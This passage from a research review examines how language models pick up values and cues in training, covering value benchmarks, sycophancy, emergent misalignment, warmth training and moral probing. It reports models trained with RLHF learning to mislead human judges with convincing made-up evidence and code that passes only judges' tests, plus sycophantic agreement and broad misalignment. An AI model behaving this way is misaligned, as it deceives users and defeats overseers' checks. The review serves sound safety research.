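- Raters judged whether each item was a deep value or a shallow preference. They classified 91% correctly for the final set of features, leaving out undecided ratings.
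- Other participants learned which value a user preferred and predicted the user's choice. They picked the option meant to express that value in 91% of 200 trials.
- A third group matched each option to its intended pair of value and feature, and was right in 98% of 210 trials.

Nine models from OpenAI, Google and Meta, the newest from April 2025, gave about 105,000 usable answers. The models averaged 0.30, and all scored below chance, from 0.23 for GPT-4.1 mini to 0.40 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. Larger models did slightly worse than smaller ones in three of five comparisons. The number of examples hardly affected the average, which was 0.31 with the fewest and 0.30 with 40.

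The Bayesian calculation would predict the last result, because none of the examples separates the value from the cue. The benchmark has no prompts in which a few examples separate the two, so it does not show whether models would correct themselves as readily as the CoinRun agents did.

The models also learned nothing lasting, because the examples were in the prompt and the researchers never changed the models' weights. The benchmark therefore measures how finished models interpret evidence about someone else. A model can predict that a user will choose formal language without preferring it. Ashkinaze and colleagues think the score measures leanings that models acquired in earlier training, and they leave fine-tuning on such examples to future work. In the Bayesian calculation, the benchmark is evidence about the starting odds. It is weaker evidence about which value a model would adopt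 if developers trained it on the same choices.

It is also debatable whether 0.30 is a bad score. The examples fit both explanations perfectly, so neither prediction is wrong, and Ashkinaze and colleagues accept that following the value is not always the reasonable choice. No group of people did the main task, and the second and third checks told participants which values were involved. People might also have guessed that a user who always chose the assistant with frequent updates simply liked frequent updates.

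Results varied widely between values. Models followed tradition 51% of the time and universalism (concern for everyone's welfare) 42% of the time, and they followed honesty and self-improvement least often. To look for a reason, the researchers asked the models to rate from 1 to 10 how common each value is and how distinct it is from other values. Each extra point for commonness went with 14% lower odds of following the value, and each extra point for distinctness went with 25% higher odds. If common values also appear more often in training text, the first result is evidence against frequency as a predictor. But the analysis was exploratory and relied on the models' own ratings.

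### Whether the cue was simpler or easier to see

A model might follow the cue rather than the value because the cue is simpler to state or because it is more available, which Hermann and colleagues use to mean easier to pick out of the input. Nobody graded the models' predictions in the benchmark, so poor observability cannot explain the low scores.

The benchmark provides some evidence against simplicity. When Ashkinaze and colleagues told the models which value a user preferred, the models chose the option that expressed it 95% of the time, so they evidently had the concepts and could recognise them in the text. For a model that has both concepts, "avoids harm" is probably about as short a rule as "gives frequent updates". The models did badly at inferring from a series of choices that the value was the reason for them.

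The wording of the options may explain why. In one published set of examples, the user prefers a legal assistant that avoids harm and gives frequent feedback. All four descriptions of that assistant mention updates. Harm avoidance is harder to spot because it appears as avoiding pitfalls in one description, checking for legal risks in another and preventing mistakes in a third. A reader looking for what the choices have in common would probably notice the updates first.

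Two follow-up tests are consistent with this. Asking models to reason before answering lowered the average score to 0.25, and their written reasoning often mentioned the superficial features. Telling them to put the user's underlying values first raised it only to 0.33, perhaps because a model can't defer to a value it hasn't identified.

Availability therefore seems the better explanation, though this is far from settled. The values were also more abstract than the features. Ashkinaze and colleagues did not vary abstraction and visibility separately, and they call the cause unclear. The game experiments have the same weakness. An agent can learn to run right without recognising a coin, so the cue in CoinRun was probably both simpler and more available. In the maze, the agent followed colour over shape. Colour takes no more words to describe than shape, but a network may need fewer steps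 to compute it.

### Models that learn to seem right

The coin agents had a correct reward but never saw a level that separated the coin from the wall. Training can also teach a cue despite including many cases that separate it from the value, if graders reward the cue. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* treats these as different problems and calls the second problem "goal misspecification". Langosco and colleagues describe one way to tell them apart, which is to score the unwanted behaviour with the original reward. Running past the coin scores badly, whereas a wrong answer that convinces the grader scores well.

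*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) studied the second problem with real graders. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers usually train a separate model to predict people's ratings and use its predictions as the reward. The researchers trained seven-billion-parameter models on two tasks. In one, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program.

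For the questions, the reward came from a model of human ratings, based either on judgements of similar arguments or on general votes for chatbot responses. For the programs, the reward depended on whether the code passed the two simplest tests available. This was close to what people did in a pilot study, where they checked each program with an average of only 2.4 simple tests. The reward agreed with people's judgements nearly as well as their judgements agreed with one another (correlations of 0.59 and 0.63).

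The researchers then paid 45 people to judge answers from before and after training, without telling them which were which. The judges had three minutes for each question and ten for each program. The last column covers only cases where the model was wrong both before and after training.

| Task and source of reward | Rise in approval | Judgements that were wrong | Wrong answers that judges accepted |
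|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, general chatbot votes | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Questions, ratings of similar arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

After training, judges approved more of the model's answers, but the answers were hardly more correct. In the second row, the judges did worse than chance after training. They spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests for them, so they were not being lazy.

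The trained models had become better at the things people check. Both the original and the trained question-answering models made up evidence, but the trained model's was more convincing, and its arguments for wrong answers contained contradictions less often. The trained programming model wrote code that was hard to read, so judges had to rely on their own tests, which even its faulty programs often passed. In one example, the trained model's program passed every test a judge wrote but only 27% of the full set. The original model's program passed 58% of the full set but typically failed the judge's first test.

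Wen and colleagues have some evidence that better grading helps. When they rewarded models for actual correctness, the models became more accurate and their wrong answers misled the judges far less. The fault was therefore in the reward, not in reinforcement learning itself. But more careful raters may not be enough. The people who rated similar arguments had no time limit, yet training on their ratings raised the judges' error rate more than training on the general votes did.

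The judges had only three minutes to read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, and the researchers did not test more skilled judges or judges with AI assistance. The models were also small and are now several years old. The experiment is still the clearest demonstration here of the role of observability, because the behaviour changed when the researchers changed what the reward could detect.

### Agreement in place of honesty

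Sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users instead of telling them the truth, may be the most familiar example of a learned cue. We would expect it from the earlier argument about an imagined chatbot, because a user who is wrong may give a higher rating to a reply that agrees with them.

*Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) reviews the evidence, including work by Sharma and colleagues. They found that people in a set of human comparisons from the AI company Anthropic were more likely to prefer responses that matched the user's beliefs. Training a model to score well on a predictor of such preferences sometimes made it agree with users rather than tell the truth. In studies from 2025, models complied with illogical medical requests up to 100% of the time, and supported either side of a moral conflict depending on whose account they read. In April 2025,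 OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model because the model had become too flattering.

None of this is as well controlled as the experiment by Wen and colleagues. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) points out that the evidence linking sycophancy to training on preferences is mostly observational and does not cleanly separate the possible causes. Models may pick up some agreeableness in pretraining, since people often agree with each other in conversation. Raters may also reward politeness, which tends to accompany agreement. (Training for warmth can make models less accurate too, as the next section describes.)

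Researchers disagree about whether more data would help. *Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (2026) argues that no amount of preference data can remove sycophancy. A comparison records only which of two responses someone preferred, and people tend to see agreeable responses as better, so the data cannot fully separate quality from agreement. This is plausible if the new comparisons resemble the old ones. As the Bayesian calculation showed, more data favours the cue if graders follow it in most cases where it conflicts with the value. But different comparisons might help. A developer could collect cases in which the user is demonstrably wrong and have experts judge them, much as Langosco and colleagues moved the coin in a few levels.

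Training models directly against sycophancy has some effect. *Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories* (2025) compares several remedies on three open models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. In one test, the models were right 52–58% of the time without pressure to agree but only 12–18% of the time with it, so they often abandoned answers they could get right. Telling them to check their answers changed accuracy by between −8 and +3 percentage points. A standard form of reinforcement learning recovered 12 to 32 points but left the models 13 to 21 points below their accuracy without pressure.

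*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* proposes changing preference training itself so that the model can't end up agreeing with the user's stated view more often than it did before. The model otherwise stays as close as possible to what ordinary training would have produced. This would stop training from increasing the model's reliance on the cue, but a model that was already too agreeable could stay that way.

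## Experiments on how training for one value changes others

Training a model to be less sycophantic may also make it blunter, less patient or more willing to contradict a doctor. Most of the experiments so far measured only the value or cue that the researchers varied. In one exception, training on the animal welfare documents also made a model more compassionate towards humans. If such side effects are common, the number of training examples relevant to a value will often be a poor guide to how strongly a model ends up holding it.

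### Sixty-six values, one at a time

Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) made the broadest measurements of these side effects in *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, training models on a single value and then testing them on 66. They are a different team from Liu, Xu and colleagues, who ran the experiments on party and religion.

The values come from Anthropic's constitution, which describes how its Claude models should behave. Other researchers had already split the constitution into 211 principles. A language model picked out 106 that each described one clear behaviour, could show up in a single exchange, and had an opposite that a model would be willing to write. The researchers then removed duplicates and a few unsuitable cases by hand.

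Each principle needed examples of the opposite behaviour. Models decline to write such examples for some of the most serious principles, such as refusing to help with biological weapons, so these were left out. Most of the remaining 66 principles concern a chatbot's everyday judgement, such as giving honest feedback on a weak story, fixing only the bug the user asked about, and not sharing personal opinions on contested politics. The results may not carry over to values that matter more for safety.

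Liu, Bhatia and colleagues started with four pretrained-only models from the OLMo and Qwen families, with between 7 and 32 billion parameters. Before DPO, they taught each model to follow instructions, using examples that didn't touch on any of the 66 values. They then took response pairs from six public collections and used another model to judge which response in each pair better fitted each value. They assigned each pair to at most one value and gave every value exactly 4,000 pairs. Differences between values in this part of the experiment therefore cannot come from the number of post-training examples, although the pretraining data may have covered some values far more than others.

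To use equal numbers of preference pairs for each value, the researchers had to drop 17 of the 66 values from DPO because the public data contained too few suitable pairs. The data had 275,377 pairs that bore on at least one value, more than the 264,000 needed for 66 sets of 4,000, but they were unevenly spread across the values. A developer who relies on such collections may hardly train some values at all, however simple those values are. For SFT, the researchers had a model write 5,000 examples for each value, so they could train on all 66.

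Each test scenario forces a choice between two values. In one, a gardener wants a plain yes or no on whether to prune roses before a frost and has no time to consult local experts, so a direct answer conflicts with caution about what the model can't know. After quality checks, 11,188 scenarios remained, about 340 for each value. A language model rated how closely each response followed the value being tested, giving each value an average score between 0 and 1.

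The *generalisation score* compares a value's average before training, a, with its average after training on some other value, a′. If the average rises, the score is (a′ − a) ÷ (1 − a), the share of the possible rise that occurred. If it falls, the score is (a′ − a) ÷ a, the share of the possible fall that occurred, expressed as a negative number.

Suppose that training a model to avoid padding raises its average for giving clear answers from 0.60 to 0.70, but lowers its average for admitting uncertainty from 0.60 to 0.45. The scores are 0.10 ÷ 0.40 = 0.25 for clear answers and −0.15 ÷ 0.60 = −0.25 for admitting uncertainty. A rise from 0.90 to 0.925 would also score 0.25, so equal scores can represent different changes in behaviour.

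For each model and training method, the scores form a matrix with a row for each of the 49 trained values and a column for each of the 66 tested values. Training on a value closed an average of 26% to 42% of the gap for that value, depending on the model and method. Other values also moved, though less. In the 8-billion-parameter Qwen model after DPO, the average score for the trained value was 0.33, while the average change in any other value, ignoring direction, was 0.18. The largest fall was 0.79. Some of the 0.18 must be noise, because ignoring direction turns random movement into a positive average, but other models showed much the same pattern of changes.

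Because each scenario forces a choice between two values, the test measures which values a model puts first. A response that follows one value will usually go against the other, so training can hardly raise all 66 averages together. If training on honesty made a model better in every respect, the matrix would mostly fail to show it.

Liu, Bhatia and colleagues published the individual scores as colour-coded grids, but did not rank the values by how far each moved under its own training or spread to others. Because each value had the same number of training examples, such a ranking would be direct evidence of which values are easiest to teach. They have released their data, so someone could compare each value's score under its own training with measures of how simple the value is or how often it appears in pretraining data.

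### Predicting which values move together

The researchers also tried to predict the matrix before training. For each value, they prompted the model to write some responses that followed the value and others that went against it. They averaged the model's activations (the lists of numbers it computes as it processes text) for each group and subtracted one average from the other. The result, called a persona vector, is a direction in the model's internal activity that stands for the value.

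They then compared the directions for each pair of values using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposites. If this similarity predicts side effects, pairs with more similar directions should also have higher generalisation scores. A rank correlation measures how well the ranking of pairs by similarity matches their ranking by generalisation score, from 1 for perfect agreement to 0 for none.

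The best methods based on activations reached a moderate correlation of 0.45. Squaring this gives about 0.2, so activations seem to account for about a fifth of the variation in the rankings. Comparing the values' written definitions gave a correlation of only 0.05, which is close to useless.

Two values can have similar definitions but require different behaviour. One of the 66 values is to give practical safety information to people who are set on a risky activity, and another is to avoid enabling self-destructive patterns. Both definitions are about risk and warn against being judgemental or paternalistic, but the values could require opposite replies to the same drug user. The program that compared definitions did much better when the researchers gave it example responses instead, though still not as well as the activations, so much of its failure came from the definitions themselves.

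If a value's wording barely helps predict which other values will change when a model is trained on it, the length of that wording may not be much of a guide to how easily a model learns the value either. This may matter for the simplicity criterion, because it is tempting to judge a value's simplicity by how briefly someone can state it in English.

Similarity between two values is the same in both directions, but training effects need not be. For example, training on honest feedback might make a model much more willing to disagree with experts, while training on disagreement with experts has little effect on honest feedback. To measure how much this limits predictors based on similarity, the researchers compared each matrix of training effects with a version that averages the two directions. The correlation was 0.89, which they give as the ceiling for such predictors.

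The correlation of 0.89 overstates the symmetry because each score makes up half of the average it is compared with. By a rough calculation, the correlation would be about 0.71 even if the effect of A on B were unrelated to the effect of B on A. A figure of 0.89 implies a correlation of about 0.6 between the two effects, so spread is often mutual, but there are many exceptions.

Training a different model predicts how a value will spread much better than activations do. With the same training method, the matrices for different models correlated at 0.87 to 0.94, across two families and a roughly fourfold range of sizes. To predict how a value will spread in a 32-billion-parameter model, it would be better to try training a 7-billion-parameter one than to inspect the large model's activations, at least among models as similar as these.

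Changing the training method made more difference than changing the model. For the same model, the DPO and SFT matrices had correlations of only 0.60 to 0.69. Some of that difference may come from the examples and starting points, which also differed between the two methods. A single Qwen model wrote the SFT examples, labelled the DPO pairs, wrote the test scenarios and judged the responses, so its quirks could have made the different models' matrices more alike.

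Earlier results support the same conclusion, but less strongly. The pilot study, described in Liu's *may research note*, used nine prohibitions, such as not telling white lies and not using stereotypes. Persona vectors predicted how training on one value changed the others with a correlation of 0.32, compared with about 0.63 for training another model and 0.8 for repeating the training on a different split of the data. There were only 72 pairs of values to compare. *Where Do LLM Values Come From?* also reports generally positive correlations between predicted and actual changes in values during SFT and DPO, even with training data on narrow topics, but warns about confounding factors.

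Liu, Bhatia and colleagues used the same directions to sort a longer list of 266 values that other researchers had found in Claude's conversations. They describe four groups: attunement to people's feelings and relationships, rigour in reasoning and work, stewardship of society and third parties, and integrity. These groups matched the patterns of spread better than two existing classifications did, but they are loose, and a second model grouped many of the values differently.

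They also tested whether values last longer when trained alongside similar ones. They trained the 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on 64 different sets of six values, with 2,000 pairs per value. They then inserted into a conversation a reply that went against the trained values, had the user ask for more, and checked whether the model returned to those values. Models trained on sets with similar directions returned more often, with a correlation of 0.43. The correlation for similar definitions was 0.12, which could easily be chance.

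This supports the proposal that a value takes hold more firmly when training also covers related values, but the number of examples of each behaviour might explain the result just as well. When six values call for much the same behaviour, the model in effect gets 12,000 examples of it, compared with 2,000 for each value in an unrelated set. An experimenter could separate these explanations by training on one value with 12,000 pairs and comparing its durability with that of six similar values.

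### Bad traits that spread

Training a model on a narrow task can make it misaligned more broadly, a side effect called *emergent misalignment*. Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models to write code with security flaws without telling the user about them. The models then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code, including to someone who had only said they were bored. In a control experiment, the user asked for the flawed code for teaching purposes, so writing it did not imply ill will, and the broad misalignment disappeared.

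*Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* (2026) describes related research that fits this explanation. Making a bad trait less surprising to the model reduced emergent misalignment, perhaps because the model then needed to change less during training.

Turner and colleagues also produced broad misalignment by training models on other narrow datasets, which contained bad medical advice, risky financial advice or reckless suggestions about extreme sports. These datasets are an unusually clean test of whether a model learns a broad rule or a narrow one. A model trained on bad medical advice could learn to give bad advice in general, or to give bad advice about medicine and behave well otherwise. Both rules fit every training example, so which one the model learns depends on its initial bias.

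Soligo, Turner and colleagues compared the broad and narrow outcomes directly and concluded that the broad one is easier to learn. According to *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026), they measured ease by efficiency and stability. Efficiency is how much a change to the model's weights reduces its training error relative to the size of the change. Suppose one change makes a model bad at everything, and another of equal size makes it bad only at medicine. If the first halves the error on the medical examples and the second cuts it by a third, the first is more efficient. Stability is how well the model keeps fitting the examples when someone slightly disturbs what it has learned.

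In a similar summary of the findings, *Follow the Gradient* (2026) reports that the broad solution was more stable, had a lower training error, and had more influence on how the model predicts ordinary pretraining text.

This is the closest thing to a direct test of whether a language model learns simpler rules more easily. "Give bad advice" is a shorter rule than "give bad advice about medicine but good advice about everything else", and the model learned it more easily. This test is more relevant than the small-network experiments because the model already had the concepts and a developer could plausibly make the same mistake.

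But the model may have learned the broad disposition readily because its pretraining text contained many examples of generally bad characters and far fewer of people who are bad only about medicine, which would make the broad disposition more useful for predicting that text. The result would then be due to fit with pretraining rather than simplicity. To separate these explanations, an experimenter would need to compare a narrow trait that is common in human writing with a broad one that is rare.

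Zhang and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on risky financial advice, varying how the learning rate rose and fell during training. They were looking for a run that fitted the advice as well as the others but caused less harm elsewhere. No run did so to a meaningful extent. Across several models and datasets, misalignment usually grew as the model fitted its narrow examples better. The learning-rate search covered only one model and one dataset, so it shows that fitting the advice without the wider harm is hard to achieve by accident but may still be possible.

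Part of the effect may come from narrow training itself rather than from learning to be bad. Zhang and colleagues also trained models on answers that people had written to chemistry questions online. The most downvoted answers caused more broad misalignment than the most upvoted ones, but even the upvoted answers caused some. Good chemistry answers don't teach malice, so it's more likely that any narrow training weakens some of the model's earlier safety training, much as general instruction training weakened compassion for animals.

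### Whether the model takes on a character

A popular explanation of emergent misalignment is that the model takes on a character it learned in pretraining. *Sparse autoencoders*, which break a model's activations into separate features, provide some evidence for this. OpenAI's *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes a "toxic persona" feature that, when amplified, pushed a model towards misalignment more strongly than any other feature. The pretraining documents that activated it most strongly contained quotations from morally questionable characters. Certain prompts that try to bypass a model's safety training by giving it a different identity also activated it strongly.

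*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) traced features of this kind to their likely origins. In four open models, training on misaligned data strengthened features related to sarcasm, deception and manipulation, and weakened features related to safety and to being an assistant. Turning up single features made well-behaved models give misaligned responses up to 62% of the time, and adjusting them in misaligned models brought the rate nearly back to normal. The researchers searched a million web documents for text linked to these features and repeatedly found stories about villains and domination.

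If this is right, frequency in pretraining matters indirectly. The model would learn from villains in novels that certain bad traits occur together, and training on a few thousand lines of insecure code could then bring out all of them.

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) dispute this account in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, arguing that misalignment spreads mainly to prompts that resemble the training data. They collected 822 real user prompts that a model could plausibly answer harmfully. Before any narrow training, they measured how far the model's activations for each prompt were from its average activations for the training prompts. They then trained the model and had another model score how evil its answers were.

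Models gave more harmful answers to prompts closer to the training data. The correlation between distance and harm averaged −0.73 over 12 combinations of model and dataset, compared with −0.07 for models without the narrow training. Persona vectors predicted the spread of ordinary values less accurately, but the two results are not comparable because Li, Dai and colleagues averaged harm scores over groups of up to 20 prompts at similar distances, which smooths out much of the variation between individual prompts. They also reported the result from the model layer with the strongest correlation, although many other layers showed the same trend.

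For the three datasets of bad advice, open-ended prompts, such as a request for a poem, were closer to the training data than restrictive ones, such as a request for a translation. Open-ended prompts also leave more room for a harmful answer, so some of the apparent effect of distance could come from open-endedness. This doesn't explain the result for insecure code, where the researchers found no strong link between open-endedness and distance.

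The format of the training data can also limit how far a trait spreads, even when the number of examples and their message stay the same. Li, Dai and colleagues rewrote bad medical advice as programming tasks and insecure code as advice, without changing the content. On average, the code versions caused about half as much broad misalignment as the advice versions. The test questions were ordinary conversation, which is closer to advice than to code.

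Earlier work had found that models trained on different bad datasets all changed in nearly the same internal direction, which suggested a single general disposition. Li, Dai and colleagues confirmed this for datasets in similar formats. In an OLMo model, the directions for bad medical and bad financial advice had a similarity of 0.77, but those for bad medical advice and insecure code were essentially unrelated, with a similarity of −0.04. Removing the insecure-code direction from the model trained on bad medical advice made that model more misaligned.

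The researchers also compared the trained models with models prompted to be evil. The prompted models' harmfulness did not vary by topic as the distance account would predict, so the researchers reject the idea that training switches the model to an evil character. This result is strong evidence against a complete switch, but it does not rule out a weaker version of the character account, in which training makes the character more likely to appear and resemblance to the training data helps to bring it out.

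This dispute affects how to interpret the narrow-against-broad test for values. If there is one general disposition, a value learned in one area should carry over to almost any other. If Li, Dai and colleagues are right, the value carries over less as situations differ more from those in training, so the variety of the training examples matters more than how compact the underlying rule is.

### Side effects of good values

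Training a model for a good value can also give it unwanted ones. Ibrahim and colleagues, in *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), trained models on responses reworded to sound warmer. The rewording instructions called for empathy, reassurance and the tone of a trusted friend, with every factual detail unchanged. Liu, Bhatia and colleagues report that the trained models nevertheless made substantially more errors and became more sycophantic. The models were also more likely to promote conspiracy theories.

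Counting examples would not have predicted this, because if the rewording worked as intended, no example rewarded a false statement. The model may have learned the connection in pretraining, since people comforting a friend seldom correct the friend's facts. The instructions to validate the user's feelings may also have contributed, because a model could easily extend them to the user's beliefs.

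In *How Value Induction Reshapes LLM Behaviour*, Arora, Schluter and colleagues (2026) found similar effects for a wider range of values. They fine-tuned models on parts of existing preference datasets that favoured a particular value. This also strengthened related values, and sometimes contrasting ones. Training for positive values made the models safer. But training for any of the values made the models use more human-like language and become more validating and sycophantic. Since this happened whatever the value, the models may also have been learning something the datasets have in common, such as raters' preference for agreeable responses.

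Good traits can spread too. Jagadeesh and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) start from the evidence on emergent misalignment and ask whether beneficial behaviour can generalise as widely and withstand pressure. They used reinforcement learning to train specific positive traits, which Liu, Bhatia and colleagues summarise as producing broadly aligned behaviour on a variety of tests. This result is only loosely comparable with Liu, Bhatia and colleagues' own matrix, where a gain in one value nearly always comes with a loss in another.

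*Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas* (2026) reports a smaller experiment, in which a model trained to be helpful but not safe was fine-tuned on examples that followed a constitution. The examples left out some categories of harm, but the model became safer in those categories too. It is hard to tell from this how much of a value the model had learned, because a model with no habit of refusing has a lot of room to improve, and a general tendency to refuse anything that looks dangerous would produce the same gain.

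The same researchers wrote constitutions from different ethical perspectives and compared the resulting models. The ranking of the perspectives could change significantly as the tests moved further from the training examples. The set of values that models seem to have learned best by the end of training may therefore not be the one that generalises furthest.

Developers may be able to influence which value a model takes from ambiguous examples. Chloe Li and colleagues at Anthropic trained two models on synthetic documents about how an AI should behave. One model's documents attributed certain cheese preferences to a concern for affordability, while the other's attributed the same preferences to favouring America. The researchers then fine-tuned both models on identical examples of cheese preferences. Each model generalised towards the value described in its own documents.

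The cheese choices are ambiguous in the same way as the coin against the wall in CoinRun, because more than one value explains every example. Both models saw the same number of examples, and the preferred choice was equally visible in both cases, so neither factor can explain why the models diverged. The documents had evidently changed which explanation each model favoured before it saw the examples. They could have done this by making one value more familiar, or by stating that it was the reason for the preferences. A useful follow-up would give both models equal numbers of documents about affordability and America, and vary only which of the two the documents connect to cheese.

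## Values observed during training and in finished models

The cheese experiment could isolate one influence because its two models differed only in their training documents. Other researchers observe training that is closer to what developers do in practice. They test checkpoints to see when a moral distinction or an opinion appears, or finished models to see which values are strong. These studies cover more models and more realistic data than most controlled experiments, but they usually can't separate possible causes.

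### Moral distinctions in pretraining

To follow a value, a model has to distinguish situations where the value applies from those where it doesn't. In *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) looked for the beginnings of this ability in OLMo-2 1B, a small open language model. Reblitz-Richardson took 37 checkpoints from the first 36,000 steps of pretraining (about 76 billion tokens) and, at each one, trained linear probes to tell two kinds of sentence apart. Linear probes are simple classifiers that read the model's internal activity.

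Some pairs of sentences differed in one morally loaded word, such as "She betrayed the woman" and "She greeted the woman". Others kept the action the same and changed its context, such as lying to one's parents to protect a younger brother or to humiliate him. For comparison, Reblitz-Richardson also ran tests contrasting positive with negative adjectives and grammatical with ungrammatical sentences.

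| Distinction | First checkpoint with 70% accuracy | Accuracy at step 36,000 | Accuracy from word counts alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morally loaded or neutral word | 1,000 | 96% | 86% |
| Positive or negative adjective | 2,000 | 98% | 80% |
| Moral quality that depends on context | 5,000 | 77% | 63% |
| Grammatical or ungrammatical | 6,000 | 77% | 59% |

This order fits Michaelov and colleagues' finding that language models learn the frequencies of single words before longer patterns. But the last column shows that the probe succeeded sooner when the sentences were easier to separate by counting words, so the order may reflect the wording of each dataset rather than how hard the distinction is. Reblitz-Richardson gives the same warning.

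A transfer test gives better evidence that the model registers context. Reblitz-Richardson trained a probe on three of the four kinds of context pair and tested it on the fourth, which shared almost no key words with the others. On the finished model, the probe was right 85% of the time, compared with 60% for a classifier that counts words. The ability developed between steps 2,000 and 9,000 and then held steady. But the probe may have learned something simpler than morality, such as pleasantness. Words like "protect" and "safe" are more pleasant than "humiliate" and "hurt", so a probe that detected pleasantness could also transfer between kinds of pair.

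In *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026), Reblitz-Richardson used the same checkpoints to study separately the six moral concerns of Moral Foundations Theory, a psychological account of human moral judgement: care, fairness, loyalty, authority, sanctity and liberty. In the finished model, the probes for all six reached 100% accuracy in at least one layer, on small test sets, so these results can't be used to rank the concerns. During training, the probes' average accuracy rose from 51% (chance level) at the start to 73% at step 1,000 and 97% at step 5,000.

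An average of 97% across the six concerns means that none was below 82%, although it cannot show which came first. By then the model had trained on roughly 0.5% of its eventual training text. How often a broad moral concern appears in pretraining data therefore seems to matter little for whether a model can eventually recognise it. A much rarer concern, such as the welfare of farmed fish, might be different.

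Reblitz-Richardson also compared the directions the six probes had found in the model's internal activity. Their average cosine similarity rose from 0.06 at the start to 0.34 at step 5,000, then fell slowly to 0.29. Six non-moral concepts, such as tense and topic, averaged only 0.013 in the finished model. This looks a little like Saxe and colleagues' theory, in which a network learns a broad distinction before the narrower ones within it, but the later fall is small. Moral sentences are also emotional, and Reblitz-Richardson leaves open whether the shared part is about morality or emotion.

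Post-training appears to adjust moral distinctions that models learned in pretraining. According to *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026), models that have only been pretrained already separate five moral foundations, and post-training changes this structure selectively, in ways that vary between training pipelines.

One small experiment tested whether more moral text makes the distinctions harder to disrupt. Reblitz-Richardson took the checkpoint at step 1,000 and fine-tuned copies of it on fables and fairy tales, on repeated declarations such as "Stealing is wrong", or on writing by Darwin. Probes were 74% or 75% accurate on all three copies. Reblitz-Richardson then added random noise to each copy's internal activity until the probes failed. After correction for differences in scale, the probes worked up to a noise level of 1.37 on the copy trained on declarations,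 compared with 1.75 and 1.87 on the other two.

Training on half a million tokens of explicit moral declarations therefore made the distinctions more fragile than training on Darwin's prose did. The difference between the declarations and the fables is barely distinguishable from chance. If it is real, the likely reason is that the declarations repeated a few templates, which the model memorised. The number of moral examples would then overstate how much the model learns from them, as one would expect from the argument for varied training situations.

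All these tests measure what a model represents, which need not govern how it acts.

### Stances during post-training

In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) tracked the stances in models' written answers throughout post-training. They selected 50 questions on each of 11 contested topics, including abortion, immigration and climate change, from a collection of prompts written by people in 75 countries. At each checkpoint, the model wrote five answers to every question. GPT-4o then estimated the probability that each answer supported the topic, opposed it or was neutral. Two of the researchers checked 100 of these classifications, with 92% agreement.

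They used two measures. *Drift magnitude* is the change in the average probability of a stance between the start and end of a training stage. *Drift time* is the share of the stage's steps that pass before the probability comes within the margin of error of its highest or lowest point. For example, if the probability of a neutral answer starts at 0.30 and ends at 0.68, the drift magnitude is 0.38. If it peaks at 0.70 with a margin of error of 0.04, and first reaches 0.66 at step 200 of 2,000, the drift time is 0.10.

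The researchers first used supervised fine-tuning (SFT) to train Llama and Qwen models that had only been pretrained. The models had three to eight billion parameters, and each was trained on one of two public datasets. WildChat contains real conversations between people and chatbots, and Alpaca contains synthetic tasks with answers by an OpenAI model. On immigration, training on WildChat raised the smallest Llama model's probability of a neutral answer by 0.38, and the probability was close to its peak after 9% of the training steps. Training on Alpaca raised the probability of a neutral answer by only 0.01 and that of a supportive answer by 0.15.

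Among the examples that Bhatia and colleagues sampled on the 11 topics, 72% of those from WildChat were neutral and 67% of those from Alpaca were supportive. The models moved towards whichever stance was most common in their training examples, although nobody had built either dataset to teach opinions. This supports frequency, meaning how many relevant examples favour each side, as a predictor.

Some of the early change may come from learning a format. A model that has only been pretrained often continues a question instead of answering it, so just learning to answer could change how GPT-4o classifies its responses. WildChat's replies also come from a chatbot that tended to give cautious, noncommittal answers, and a model could copy that manner on every topic without acquiring a view on any of them.

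Bhatia and colleagues then applied preference training, using two popular datasets and three methods: DPO, its variant SimPO, and proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a method of RL from human feedback. They conclude that preference training caused "minimal to no" drift, but their figures for one of the datasets suggest more. The table shows changes in the probability of a supportive answer.

| Topic | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
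|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion | +0.05 | +0.07 | +0.11 |
| Immigration | +0.11 | +0.02 | +0.18 |
| Climate change | +0.20 | +0.01 | +0.27 |

Several of these changes are larger than the 0.15 change that Alpaca produced on immigration. The probability of a neutral answer also fell in all nine cases, by 0.05 to 0.24. Preference training seems to have made the models more likely to take a side, even where it hardly changed the balance between support and opposition.

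Bhatia and colleagues explain convincingly that the effect wasn't larger because, in both datasets, the preferred and rejected responses usually took much the same stance and differed in length, tone or style. The model can't learn which stance to take from such pairs, however many of them mention immigration. The same problem arose in the Bayesian calculation with accurate answers that are also confident.

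To test this explanation, the researchers had another model write a supportive and an opposing response to each of 9,453 prompts. They marked either all the supportive responses or all the opposing ones as better. When the supportive responses were marked as better, DPO raised the small Llama model's support for immigration by 0.53 and SimPO raised it by 0.15. When the opposing responses were marked as better, DPO moved the model only partway towards opposition, which did not become its main stance. The model's existing leaning was therefore easier to strengthen than to reverse.

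PPO changed almost nothing in either direction. Bhatia and colleagues attribute this to PPO's penalty for departing from the model that SFT produced, and a smaller penalty did allow larger changes. But PPO had raised support for immigration by 0.11 on the ordinary dataset, where the two responses in a pair rarely disagreed, while the change was 0.00 on pairs that explicitly favoured support. The contrast between responses can't explain that difference, though the runs may have differed in other ways.

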